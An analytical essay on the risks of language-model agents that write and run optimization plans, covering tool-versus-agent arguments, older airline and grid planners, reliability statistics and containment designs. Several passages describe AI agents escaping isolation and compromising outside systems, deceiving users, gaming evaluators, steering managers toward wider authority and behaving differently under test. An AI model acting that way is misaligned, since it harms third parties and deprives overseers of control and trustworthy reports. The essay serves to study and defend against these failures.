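The fixed check still protects the machines from that plan, because the control system tests every plan it receives, wherever it came from. But the order for permits never passes through the check, so the check can't block it. And if the agent's code can edit the folder that holds the checking program, the machines may not be protected either.

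Two systems with identical solvers can carry very different risks, because what a system can do depends on its code's permissions as well as its solver. PEARL's code ran in a sandbox, for example, while OptiCycle's did not.

### A human executor can accept a new kind of plan

A manager who reads that 30 permits would raise profit by 90 may well approve the purchase. That is often the right decision, and the ability to make it is a good reason to have a manager. But the set of plans she accepts then depends on what the model writes to her. If E(m) is the set she would accept after message m, the system can get any plan accepted that is in the union of E(m) over all the messages the model can write. The choice of message widens the executor's set just as the choice of formulation widened the solver's.

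A person is a strong check when the alternatives are easy to understand. *Tools versus agents* describes an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and offers two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases, and anybody could choose between them. But the largest OR-License task had about 16 million variables and constraints, and a manager who receives a plan of that size has to rely on a summary. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary may leave out an important drawback or present the plan in its most attractive light. Gwern adds that users check a system's answers less as they come to trust it.

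The new kind of plan may include a larger role for the system itself. According to *Tools want to become agents*, a planning tool should look for the most effective use of everything its owner controls, including the tool. The plant's agent might correctly report that permit prices change while it waits for approval and that it could save money by placing the orders itself. If the manager agrees to this one proposal, she gives up her say in many later ones. This could happen even if the model has no aim beyond the plant's profit.

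People can narrow the set as well as widen it. A production manager may refuse to reset a line for five units of A even though the plan passes every formal test. If a plan must satisfy both the manager and the fixed check, she can veto plans in E, but persuading her cannot get a plan outside E accepted.

### Repeated plans can do what a single plan cannot

Checking each plan separately may miss a breach of a cumulative limit. Suppose the regulator also limits the plant to 4,000 units of emissions a year. The best weekly plan emits 90 units and passes the check every time, but by the end of week 45 the plant has emitted 4,050. Adding a running total to the check solves this particular problem.

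Feedback is harder to handle because each plan changes the data for the next one. Suppose customers who can't get enough of A turn to a competitor. The plant makes five units, the next forecast shows less demand, and the model lowers the limit on A. After some months the plant has left the market for A, although none of the plans included that decision and each was sensible given its data.

A system can also learn to use this feedback. Gwern gives the example of YouTube, which replaced a program that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The new program still chose from a list of videos, but its repeated choices changed what people watched. Gwern quotes the method's lead author as saying, "We can really lead the users toward a different state", and reports that the same researcher called it YouTube's largest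 improvement from a single launch in two years. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to build such systems.

Whether a planning agent learns to steer the plant over a year depends largely on its memory and on what its training rewards. An agent that was trained on single plans and starts afresh each week has had little opportunity to learn this, though it can still cause drift by accident, as in the example of product A. An agent that keeps records and is rewarded for annual profit could learn that a worse plan now brings better data later.

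### Karnofsky's tools

These cases bear on an older dispute over whether people can benefit from powerful AI without letting it act. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticized a charity that worked on the dangers of AI for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate the best action, but an agent carries it out, while a tool explains it along with its likely effects and the alternatives. He saw no reason to expect the explanation to be deceptive, because neither the calculation nor the explanation is an instruction to maximize anything.

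Karnofsky did not think better goals would make agents safe enough. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if someone switched on an extremely powerful agent with a goal that a hundred experts had checked. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way, and that a tool lets people see each result before they go further.

A solver is a tool in this sense. So is a language model with a solver, as long as the harness only displays the plan, as OptiGuide does with its answers to what-if questions. According to *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky also allowed that a tool might use a safe set of simple actions, fixed in advance, to collect more data. People could remove particular steps of human review once experience showed that the system worked as intended. An agent that queries a company database and runs a solver in a sandbox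 fits this description.

However, Karnofsky's definition does not say where the list of possible actions comes from. For Google Maps, his main example, the roads on the map determine it. When a language model writes the formulation, the list can contain anything the model can describe, so safety depends on the person who reads the proposal. Karnofsky could fairly answer that a proposal harms nobody until someone acts on it. But his expectation of honest explanations may fail if training rewards the model for proposals that people accept, because the model could learn to write persuasive proposals.

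Tools often become agents through the same gradual removal of review that he considered safe. One commenter on his essay, a system administrator, described writing programs that answer a question and then, once they prove reliable, letting them act with as little human input as possible. The commenter had learned how to do this safely from many errors, and still ran into surprises.

### Gwern's economic and technical pressure

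Gwern expects tools to lose out to agents because agents are more useful and more intelligent. Part of his case is a short proof that a good enough agent can always do at least as well as a tool, and better whenever some action helps, because an agent that only communicates is a tool. The same logic applies to the permit example. Setting p to zero gives back the original formulation, so the best profit with permits can't be lower than 1,650, and at a price of 2 it is 1,740.

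The proof holds only if the system correctly identifies when not to act, an assumption Gwern states himself. The plant illustrates this, because the larger menu leads to a lower profit when the true price is 6 but the recorded price is 2. The comparison also measures success only by the objective, so it doesn't measure harm that the objective leaves out.

His economic argument is that people slow the system down. If human supervision takes half the time of each decision, eliminating all the other work can at most double the speed. The pressure to remove the person grows as the software improves. Suppose an agent needs nine hours to prepare a plan and a manager needs one to review it. Dropping the review cuts the total time by a tenth. If a later agent needs only six minutes, dropping the review makes the process eleven times as fast.

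Human help may also lose its value. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves and later picked among the computer's suggestions. According to Gwern, from around 2007 players increasingly won by exploiting the mistakes of the humans they played against, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

This pressure varies widely between planning tasks. FM Logistic's program assigns picking tours throughout the shift, so approving each tour would be a burden, and the company does without it. A factory that plans once a week loses little by waiting an hour for a manager's approval, and the plan may improve because the manager knows things about customers and machines that aren't in the data.

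Gwern argues on technical grounds that a system thinks better when it can act, for example by choosing which data to examine, how long to compute and which experiment to try next. The results for optimization agents support him, because OptiCycle was far more accurate when it ran code and read the output than when it worked in a single pass. But all of those actions took place on the researchers' computers. An agent can test a hundred formulations without ordering any permits, so a company can get most of this benefit while keeping the set of accepted plans small.

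If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, goes further and argues that engineers cannot simply decide to make docile tools. It says that training AI systems to be effective tends to make them more driven, and that companies want agents because their customers do. If this is right, a harness that only displays plans still limits what the system can do today, but a more driven model would put more pressure on the people who read the plans.

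### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, agreed that AI would become extremely capable but questioned whether that capability had to belong to an agent. He expected many separate services, each with a bounded task. In engineering design, for example, some components can propose designs and others can test and compare them, while people guide the work. No component has the task of improving itself or of bringing the whole world into some preferred state.

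Much of the safety in this scheme comes from the boundaries between components. A component cannot use or pass on information it does not have, however it encodes its messages. If the model that writes the plant's formulation never receives the broker's password, it cannot place an order directly or give the password to another component. Drexler also suggests monitoring which services a system calls. A food-production planner would normally request help with delivery, but a request for help making nerve poisons should trigger a warning. In the plant, a request for permit prices would be a much milder sign that the task was growing.

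He also thought people would keep control of the decisions that matter most. Speed gives machines an advantage in what he calls tactical tasks, such as guiding missiles and trading shares. In strategic planning, quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can instead offer equally good options for people to choose from. Current practice looks similar. Google's Borg assigns jobs to machines without waiting for approval, while Microsoft's planners remain responsible for the real supply plan.

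Buying 30 permits in a given week is a tactical decision, but entering the permit market at all is a strategic one. A language model that adds p to the weekly formulation makes that strategic decision during a tactical task, and the people who should have made it may not notice.

The general language model also undermines Drexler's assumption that a component will reliably lack skills far from its task, so that a translation system, for instance, could not steer a vehicle. The same model that writes an emission constraint can draft a letter to the regulator. Carlsmith observes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that training on large amounts of internet text is a poor way to limit what an AI system understands about its situation. Limits on passwords, memory and interfaces still work for such a model, but a company can no longer rely on it to lack knowledge or skills unrelated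 to its task.

A service that is safe by itself may also make other systems more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang* describes planning tools based on language models as largely harmless but warns that agents could exploit them later. A reliable formulation service would be as useful to an agent with a harmful goal as to a factory. Drexler acknowledges that stable components can behave unexpectedly when combined, but he considers this easier to manage than a single agent that keeps rewriting itself.

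### Carlsmith's criteria

Karnofsky separates tools from agents by whether they carry out their plans. Carlsmith looks mainly at how a system selects what it does. For him, a system engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to choose plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out. By this standard, the game-playing programs AlphaGo and MuZero are planners and a thermostat is not. A system that can only answer questions may also count if it chooses its answers to promote an objective, but a system that just writes out a business plan on request does not.

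The second criterion is strategic awareness. The models a system uses in planning must be good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. As a rough test, Carlsmith asks whether the system could use those models to answer, about as well as people can, questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. He is most concerned about systems that meet both criteria and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as research, hacking or business strategy.

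The plant's solver comes close to meeting the first criterion, because its constraints form a small model of the plant and it selects the plan that scores best. It does not meet the second, strategic awareness, because its model contains nothing about computers, regulators or being turned off. A general language model can write about all of these, but it meets the second criterion only if it also uses this knowledge when it chooses what to do.

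A language model and a solver may together meet both criteria even if neither does alone. Carlsmith illustrates this with a company that automates the strategic work of its chief executive. One component proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of them has the goal of running the company, but together they plan for it with an understanding of the wider world. A language model that chooses the variables, a solver that optimizes them and a harness that carries out the result could form a similar system. Putting a person in one of these roles helps only if that person constrains what the system does.

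A solver has no concept of power, but that no longer protects anyone if the language model has one and uses it to write the solver's action menu. A variable for buying the planning agent more computing time would look much like a fairly harmless variable for permits in the formulation, and it might also raise profit.

A system that meets the criteria would seek power only if there were also a problem with its objectives. Carlsmith cautions against assuming that a task needs human-like understanding, because such predictions have often been wrong. Self-driving cars, for example, manage with little understanding of the big picture. A model may likewise write production constraints without thinking about power, even if it could explain power well.

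Whether an agent uses what it knows in this way is an empirical question, and a related property could make the evidence harder to interpret. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adapts Carlsmith's argument by replacing strategic awareness with situational awareness, meaning that a system knows it is an AI and can tell whether it is in training or in use. A model could have situational awareness without understanding power. If it recognized a company's trial problems as a test, it might write narrow formulations during the trial and broader ones afterwards, so the trial would be weak evidence of which variables it adds in daily use.

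## Does the safety record of older industrial planners apply to these agents?

Airlines and electricity markets have used optimization software for decades, and there is no known case of it trying to gain power over the people who ran it. A company with only a few months' experience of a language-model agent may want to rely on that longer record. Whether the record applies to the agent depends on what the older software could do and what kept it harmless.

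### Crew planners pick from a list of legal trips

An airline has to find a crew for every flight at the lowest cost. By 1993, according to *Solving Airline Crew Scheduling Problems by Branch-and-Cut*, researchers had worked on this problem almost continually for 40 years. Gopalakrishnan and Johnson (2005) explain the usual method in *Airline Crew Scheduling*. One program generates legal trips that begin and end at the crew's home base and calculates the cost of each. A solver then chooses the cheapest set of trips that covers every flight exactly once. Each trip has a binary variable, which is 1 if the airline uses it.

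Their small example has six daily flights and one base. A crew may fly at most eight hours a day and must return by the second day. The cost of a trip is the number of hours the crew spends away from base without flying. Six trips are legal:

| Trip | Flights in order | Cost in hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, night, 2 | 26 |
| 2 | 1, night, 5, 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3, night, 4 | 26 |
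| 5 | 3, 6, night, 5, 4 | 20 |
| 6 | 3, night, 6, 2 | 26 |

Only trips 5 and 6 include flight 6, so the plan must use one of them. Trip 5 goes with trip 1, and trip 6 goes with trip 2. Either pair has an objective value of 46 hours. A crew that flew flights 3, 6 and 2 in one day would spend only two hours on the ground, and combining that trip with trip 2 would lower the objective value to 22. But that day has 11 hours of flying, so the generator leaves the trip off the list available to the solver.

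Real lists are far longer. Gopalakrishnan and Johnson put them at 100 million legal trips for a moderate fleet and several billion for some large ones. At United Airlines, according to *Flight Crew Scheduling*, a generator created the candidate trips and fed them to the optimizer. Software was therefore creating the options a solver chooses from long before language models did. However, the generator could only combine flights that the airline had already scheduled, and work rules determined which trips were valid, as Gershkoff (1989) describes in *Optimizing Flight Crew Schedules*. Those rules came from the US aviation regulator, union contracts and the airline itself. A language model that writes a formulation has no such restrictions unless someone adds them.

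The solver did not assign the trips to particular people either. The airline combined the trips into monthly schedules, and pilots bid for these, partly by seniority. American Airlines' program saved more than $20 million a year, according to *Recent Advances in Crew-Pairing Optimization at American Airlines*, and ten major airlines and a railroad bought it.

### Southwest's crew software falls behind

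In December 2022 a winter storm disrupted Southwest Airlines in Denver and Chicago, and the airline's crew-rescheduling system could not keep up. Southwest eventually cancelled 17,000 flights and stranded more than two million travellers (Fortune, 2025).

In *Written Testimony of Captain Casey Murray*, Murray (2023) told the US Senate on behalf of the pilots' union that Southwest Airlines used one program to reroute planes and passengers and another, SkySolver, to reassign crews. He said the first did not properly account for crews, so the two could produce conflicting plans. In Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?*, the airline's operating chief adds that many late cancellations overwhelmed SkySolver. It could not assign crews to new flights because it had no record of earlier changes to their schedules.

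Staff went back to matching crews with planes by hand, and they couldn't keep up either. Murray counts 517 flights that Southwest flew empty to get planes and crews back into position, many of them on routes it had just cancelled.

Murray blames years of underinvestment and notes that other airlines used SkySolver through the same storm without trouble, while Southwest's chief executive said the weather had pushed the technology past its limits. In both accounts, all the software did was assign crews badly, using out-of-date data.

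### A power market hides a shortage

MISO, the grid operator that runs the electricity market in much of the American Midwest, uses a mixed-integer programming solver to decide when each power plant should be on or off, according to INFORMS's *MISO*. Other methods set the plants' output and the prices. INFORMS reports savings of between $2.1 billion and $3.0 billion from 2007 through 2010, based on MISO's own yearly study. The solver can start a gas plant already on its list, but it can't build one or change the market's rules.

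California's grid operator uses a similar process, and in August 2020 it had to order power cuts for the first time since 2001. It called for cuts of about 1,000 megawatts on one evening and 500 on the next. California ISO's *Report on system and market conditions, issues and performance* (2020), written by its market monitor, found no single cause. Two of the contributing factors resemble modelling errors:

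- Planners counted on 4,300 megawatts from solar and wind, based on hours of high demand earlier in the day. In the evening hours when the cuts came, these sources delivered about 2,490 megawatts less.
- An earlier change to the process that commits extra plants had unintentionally masked a shortage. The process therefore signalled that California could export more power than it could spare.

Operators manually called on about 800 megawatts of emergency demand reductions on the first evening, and staff changed the faulty process before the next heat wave three weeks later. The monitor believes these changes played a key role in improving supply during that heat wave, when no further cuts took place.

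Both failures caused serious harm without any power-seeking. The safety record depends not only on the solver but also on whether staff can correct a bad plan in time, as operators in California could and Southwest's staff could not.

### Narrow ability or safe design

The older planners may have been harmless because their abilities were narrow. A crew optimizer's model contains flights, trips and costs, so it could not represent a way to influence the airline's managers. Or their design may have kept them harmless, because people set the rules for which options were listed and other people carried out the plans.

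These explanations make different predictions once a general language model takes over the formulation:

| Arrangement | If narrow ability gave the protection | If safe design gave the protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model adjusts a formulation through a few fixed functions | lost | kept |
| The model writes any formulation, but a fixed check tests every plan and the model has no other way to act | lost | kept |
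| The model writes any formulation and runs code with wide access | lost | lost |

In the last arrangement in the table, a company cannot rely on the old safety record under either explanation. In the first two, which explanation is correct determines whether a company can restore the protection by restricting the model. Losing a protection does not make harm certain, because in Carlsmith's argument, harm also requires a problem with the system's objectives.

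The old record can't settle the dispute because the older planners had both narrow ability and a fixed menu. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why:

new odds = old odds × P(clean record | narrow ability) / P(clean record | safe design)

Both explanations predict a clean record with a probability close to 1, so the ratio of the two probabilities is also close to 1. Someone who thought the explanations equally likely at the start would therefore still think them about equally likely after 40 years of crew schedules with a clean record.

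Simple administrative scripts provide a little more evidence. They have long run with permission to change almost anything on a computer, and they sometimes delete the wrong files, but they do not plan ways around the administrator. Narrow ability therefore seems to be enough to prevent such planning, even without a restricted menu of actions. It is still unclear whether a restricted menu would be enough for a system with broader abilities. The San Francisco school experiment was a small test in which an agent that could write code freely dropped a rule that an agent limited to fixed functions could not drop. That supports the design explanation for mistakes, but neither agent showed any sign of seeking power.

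### How much 1,000 clean runs can prove

A company could ignore the old planners and count its own agent's runs. Suppose it records 1,000 runs and finds no unauthorized act. If each run independently has a probability p of containing one, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 percent

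The true rate of unauthorized acts could be zero, but the record is also compatible with a rate of 0.3 percent of runs. If the rate were any higher, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in 20. At 0.3 percent, a company that runs its agent 100 times a day would see about two unauthorized acts a week. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

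*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a method by Littlewood and Wright for estimating the chance that future runs will all succeed. It starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After k successes and no failures, the probability that the next m runs will all succeed is (k + 1)/(k + m + 1). For 1,000 past runs and 1,000 future ones, that is only about 50 percent. If the past record also contains one failure, the probability drops to about 25 percent. Littlewood and Wright show that, after an engineer fixes the fault, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the fix changed nothing than to start counting again from zero.

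All of these figures assume that the runs are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that this assumption makes sense for some systems, such as those that reset between rare demands. An agent that keeps notes from week to week does not reset. Repeating requests can also make runs dependent. If the 1,000 runs were 20 requests made 50 times each, and the agent always treated the same request in the same way, there would be only 20 independent tests, and the upper bound would be about 14 percent.

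The bound also applies only to the system that produced the record, used in the same way. To apply a product's service history to a new environment, engineers use a proven-in-use argument. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) cites a European railway standard for such arguments. For the two highest safety levels, the standard recommends a million hours of operation, at least two years' experience with different equipment, and detailed records of even minor changes.

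Replacing a human modeller with a language model is a major change. According to *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007), data from an old system often represent a new one poorly, because the system, its use and its environment have all changed. Experts then have to estimate how the change affected reliability. Statistical methods can sometimes apply a safe record from before a change to the system after it, but according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), earlier work on self-driving cars did so by assuming that the change was an improvement. Assuming that a language model is at least as safe as a crew-trip generator would presuppose the answer to the question of whether the older planners' safety record applies.

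Smaller changes matter too. When Google changes AlphaEvolve's default model, a customer's runs from before and after the change come from different systems.

### General agents leave their assigned environment

The most relevant recent record comes from general agents, which can write code and use tools for many kinds of work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that the company was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolation in July 2026. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI calls this a "warning shot" and says no human directed the agents' dangerous actions.

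Outside researchers also investigated. Two employees of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, long enough to form their own view of the agents' behaviour but short for an incident of this size.

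There have been other incidents like the one in July. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. METR began the list for *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Eighteen cases come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that reported them anonymously. METR believes most of the 24 public cases occurred in real use. In 25 of the 44, the agent both went beyond its task and deceived the user in some way.

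Unlike the old planners' record, this one concerns the right kind of model, but nobody can calculate a rate from it because METR does not know how many runs produced the 44 cases. METR also picked the most interesting examples from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) similarly treats the cases in a METR report on models that exploited their tests as examples under particular conditions, not as evidence of how common the behaviour is. METR relies mostly on what companies publish, so the true number of incidents could be higher, and it cannot rule out more severe cases.

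### How those agents differed from solver-calling agents

OpenAI's agents in July worked under conditions that few planning departments would create:

| | OpenAI's agents in July | Agents that call a solver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | find and exploit weaknesses in software | write a formulation and compute a plan |
| Access | isolated machines that shared an internal service connected to the internet | usually Python, data files and a solver, sometimes in a sandbox |
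| Safeguards | fewer than in OpenAI's public products, and no monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | hidden validators in some tests; planners or users in the products |

The task itself made a break-out more likely, because it rewarded the skills that a break-out requires. Many of the problems may also have been impossible. The set had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, without permission, during the incident.

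Safeguards also made a large difference. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure while working on these tasks, and found that the harness and standing instructions of its public ChatGPT product can reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. This is the company's own figure, but it suggests that the setup around a general model strongly affects what it does. That fits the design explanation better than the view that only ability matters. However, restrictions protect people only if they work as intended, and these agents got internet access they were not supposed to have.

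Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the highest score in OR-License, took part in the July incident, although an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for it. A company that uses GPT-5.6 Sol to plan deliveries cannot assume that the model is too narrow to break into another company's systems, because agents running it have done so under other conditions.

As of October 2026, no comparable case involving an optimization agent appears to have been published. None of the studies from OptiMUS to OR-License reports an agent that left its assigned environment. METR's overview of its catalogue mentions no solver-calling agent, although it does not describe the 44 cases individually. In the nearest known behaviour, AlphaEvolve's programs exploited flawed evaluators but stayed inside the experiments.

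This absence is weak evidence, partly because the studies were looking for other things. For example, none of the error categories in OR-License covers unauthorized acts. The samples are also small. Even if a full search had found no unauthorized acts in GPT-5.6 Sol's 155 attempts in Claude Code, the upper bound on their rate would be 1.9 percent, or about 9 percent if the five attempts at each of the 31 tasks always had the same outcome.

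### Why ordinary planning may stay safe

A planning agent will probably cause less trouble than OpenAI's agents did in July. The OR-License results suggest that an agent can solve most planning requests without cheating. OpenAI also found that a main cause of the July incident was agents looking for solutions online instead of working them out. The answer to a factory's schedule for next week isn't online, so breaking into another company's computers would not help the agent write it.

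Nearly all the known failures also look like errors, such as the double-booked robotic scope in the hospital schedule. These mistakes can be expensive, but they are easier to guard against than deliberate evasion because the agent isn't trying to hide them from whoever checks the plan. Microsoft and Gurobi both expect people to do that check.

Even the record of general agents is partly encouraging. METR found that none of the 44 incidents involved effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A planning department can keep the same kinds of logs and has far fewer runs to watch than an AI company.

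These reasons are strongest for an agent that handles ordinary requests, has little access, and has someone reading its plans. They are weaker when a request has no feasible plan. OpenAI lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the patterns behind the July incident, and it now rewards models in training for recognizing such tasks and stopping safely. A planning agent with an infeasible formulation faces a similar situation, but ORLoopBench's training never rewarded a model for reporting that no plan exists. Even so, the agent would most likely delete a constraint, which a fixed check would catch. An agent that can also edit company records or send messages has other ways to remove the conflict, and the agents in the studies of formulation repair did not have that access.

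## Which limits can be placed around the model, and what do they cost?

A company can limit a planning agent at four points: the formulation, the code the agent runs, the finished plan, and the step that puts the plan into effect. Each limit also rules out something useful. For example, when permits cost 2 each, the plant's fixed emission check rejects the plan to buy 30, and the company gives up 90 in profit that week.

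### Editing a formulation that experts wrote

The strictest limit keeps specialists in charge of the formulation and lets the language model make only certain kinds of change to it. *Democratizing Large-Scale Re-Optimization with LLM-Guided Model Patches* (Ye, Deza and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, ReOpt-LLM, for planners whose formulation no longer fits because a machine has broken down or a rule has changed. Every change is a patch, a short record of the operation, the component it applies to, the affected entries and the new value.

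In their small example, two plants supply three customers at a minimum cost of 162. A planner writes that Plant 1 needs urgent maintenance and cannot ship anything. ReOpt-LLM handles the request in four steps:

1. A language model reads the request along with a description of the formulation, and proposes a patch that sets Plant 1's supply to zero.
2. An ordinary program converts names such as "Plant 1" into the formulation's own labels.
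3. A second call to the language model chooses a solution method, in this case one that starts from the old plan.
4. Another program applies the patch to a copy of the formulation and runs the solver. If this fails, the language model gets the error message and one more attempt.

The new plan ships everything from Plant 2 and costs 174. The patch is short enough for a planner who can't read code to compare it with her request.

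Ye and colleagues tested the system on two large applications. One schedules production and ship loading for OCP, a Moroccan phosphate company, and has about 489,000 variables on average. The other schedules final exams at Cornell University, using artificial data modelled on real terms. Each test had 30 cases, made up of six kinds of request in five versions of the problem. For comparison, another agent edited the program's code directly. These are the shares of cases, in percent, in which the edit was correct and the new plan satisfied the request:

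| Model | OCP, patches | OCP, code | Cornell, patches | Cornell, code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96.7 | 0 | 63.3 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7 | 0 | 83.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5 | 96.7 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 |

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on OCP, the study's text gives 93.3 percent instead, which is one case fewer.

Patches had a large advantage in the Cornell test, but the test's design probably inflated it. The instructions specified which form of patch to use for most of the expected requests, so the results provide little evidence about requests that nobody anticipated. The code agent may also have scored zero on OCP partly because it could edit only one small file. Still, fixed functions also beat free code in the San Francisco school experiment.

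A correct patch does not guarantee a useful plan. In one OCP case, the model made the right edit, but the best plan the solver found in 300 seconds served only 7 of 58 shipments. Letting the model choose among prepared solution methods cut the average solving time from 195 to 97 seconds. This choice carries little risk because it does not allow any plans that the formulation rules out.

ReOpt-LLM was designed to make edits reliable, and it has gaps as a safety barrier. Its full vocabulary has 13 operations, one of which removes a whole family of constraints. Designers can shorten the list, and the OCP version allows only three: changing coefficients, fixing variables and changing limits. But no constraint is protected from edits, and the language model can disable a limit without deleting it by making it a thousand times larger.

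When the model proposes several patches, the system keeps the one whose plan has the lowest cost and does not separately check what the user meant. Loosening a constraint can never raise the minimum cost, so this rule favours patches that wrongly loosen one. In the two-product plant, where the goal is to maximize profit, the system would choose a patch that dropped the emission cap, with a profit of 1,800, over a correct patch with a profit of 1,650.

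### A template for the plant

A stricter design starts from how each edit affects the set of feasible plans:

| Edit | Effect on the set of feasible plans |
| --- | --- |
| Add a constraint | shrinks it or leaves it unchanged |
| Change the objective | leaves it unchanged, though the solver may choose a different plan |
| Change a limit, a coefficient or other data | can shrink or enlarge it |
| Add a variable | can enlarge it |
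| Remove a constraint | enlarges it or leaves it unchanged |

Suppose the plant's engineer adds two constraints, A ≤ a and B ≤ b, where a and b are the week's demand for each product. The language model may fill in these two numbers but cannot change anything else in the formulation. If customers want at most 60 units of B, the model enters b = 60. The solver then returns 10 units of A and 60 of B, for a profit of 1,500.

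If the model misreads the request and enters 600, the solver returns the old plan of 5 and 75. The plant makes 15 units of B that nobody buys and earns at most 1,350, so the mistake costs at least 150. But the mistake cannot break the emission cap, because the demand limits can only remove plans from the 1,396 that the original formulation allows.

To protect the cap, the engineer has to lock the emissions per unit as well as the number 90, because entering 2 instead of 3 for product A leads to a plan that emits 100. The template must also keep new variables, such as permits, out of the emission constraint.

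*ProOPF* (2026) uses a similar data patch for electricity networks. Each patch changes one parameter of a named generator, line or junction. These edits are safe only within suitable ranges. If a model could enter any capacity for a power line, a large enough number would have the same effect as deleting the line's limit.

A template's drawbacks depend on which requests come up. Many of the OCP and Cornell requests describe a loss, such as a storm that stops ship loading, conveyors running at 80 percent or an exam slot that is no longer available. A template that only tightens constraints could handle most of these. It would block new opportunities, such as overtime, another supplier or the permit market, until an engineer added them. It would also leave the agent with no plan when the tightened constraints conflict, and a person would have to decide which one to relax.

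### Restricting the code

ReOpt-LLM's language model writes patches instead of programs, so a company using it has no generated code to contain. Most of the other agents write code, so a company has to limit what that code can access.

Blocking network access stops the code from ordering permits, sending out company data or downloading software. A list of approved packages keeps out unknown or tampered software, but it is a weak barrier on its own because Python's standard library can open network connections and delete files. Neither restriction improves the plan, since code in a perfectly sealed sandbox can still omit the emission cap and return the faulty plan as an ordinary result.

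A network block also fails if there is a route that nobody considered. OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated machines in July through an internal service that the machines shared. The isolation software may also have flaws. Formal verification can help here by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification in every case, whereas tests cover only selected cases. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme that she directs, Ammann gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The work needed for such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the program, so they are better suited to the small core that enforces the isolation than to everything that runs inside it.

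The main drawback of a network block is stale data. An agent that cannot look up today's permit price or current stock has to use whatever someone copied into the sandbox. Out-of-date data was part of the problem with Southwest's crew software. A company can give the agent fresher data through a separate service that provides prices and stock levels but accepts no orders.

### A validator the model cannot edit

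The hidden validators in ORAgentBench rejected plans that had passed the agents' own checks. A company can get the same protection by having people write a validator from the real requirements and storing it where the agent can submit plans but not change files. If the agent's model also writes the validator, the plan and the validator may contain the same misunderstanding, as GPT-5.4's did in the 3D-printing task.

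A validator is usually much simpler than a solver because it only checks whether a finished plan meets each constraint and doesn't have to search for a plan.

An agent that can keep resubmitting plans may find a gap in the validator, much as AlphaEvolve's search found gaps in its evaluators. Detailed error messages help the agent correct mistakes, but also help it find those gaps. One compromise is to give full error messages for most rules, run a few checks only on the final plan, and have a person review any plan that fails those checks.

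The validator can also accept poor plans, such as the plant's idle plan, unless it requires a minimum profit. With a minimum of 1,500, an accepted plan would earn at most 150 less than the best one in a normal week. In a week of weak demand, however, even the best plan might earn less than 1,500, and a manager would have to approve an exception.

Someone also has to keep the validator's rules up to date. Suppose the regulator raises the emission cap from 90 to 130. The best plan becomes 20 of A and 60 of B, which earns 1,800. Until someone updates the validator, it will reject that plan, and the company will earn 150 a week less than it could.

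### A simple controller that can take over

There is time to check a weekly plan before using it, but a furnace or a power grid needs continuous control. Rejecting a bad command is not enough there, because doing nothing may also be dangerous. Engineers therefore use runtime assurance, in which a complex controller normally runs the system while a monitor watches it. A simple, verified backup controller takes over before the system reaches a dangerous state. The safety proof covers the monitor and the backup, so it can hold even if nobody fully understands the complex controller.

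Take a furnace that must never exceed 900 degrees. The complex controller can raise the temperature by at most 20 degrees a minute, and the monitor reads it once a minute. After the backup cuts the heat, the temperature may rise by another 30 degrees. The monitor therefore has to hand over control whenever a reading is above

900 − 20 − 30 = 850 degrees

A furnace at exactly 850 degrees could reach 870 a minute later and peak at 900 after the heat goes off. The guarantee therefore prevents the company from running the furnace steadily above 850 degrees. If the monitor read the temperature every six seconds, it could rise by only 2 degrees between readings, and the threshold would be 868.

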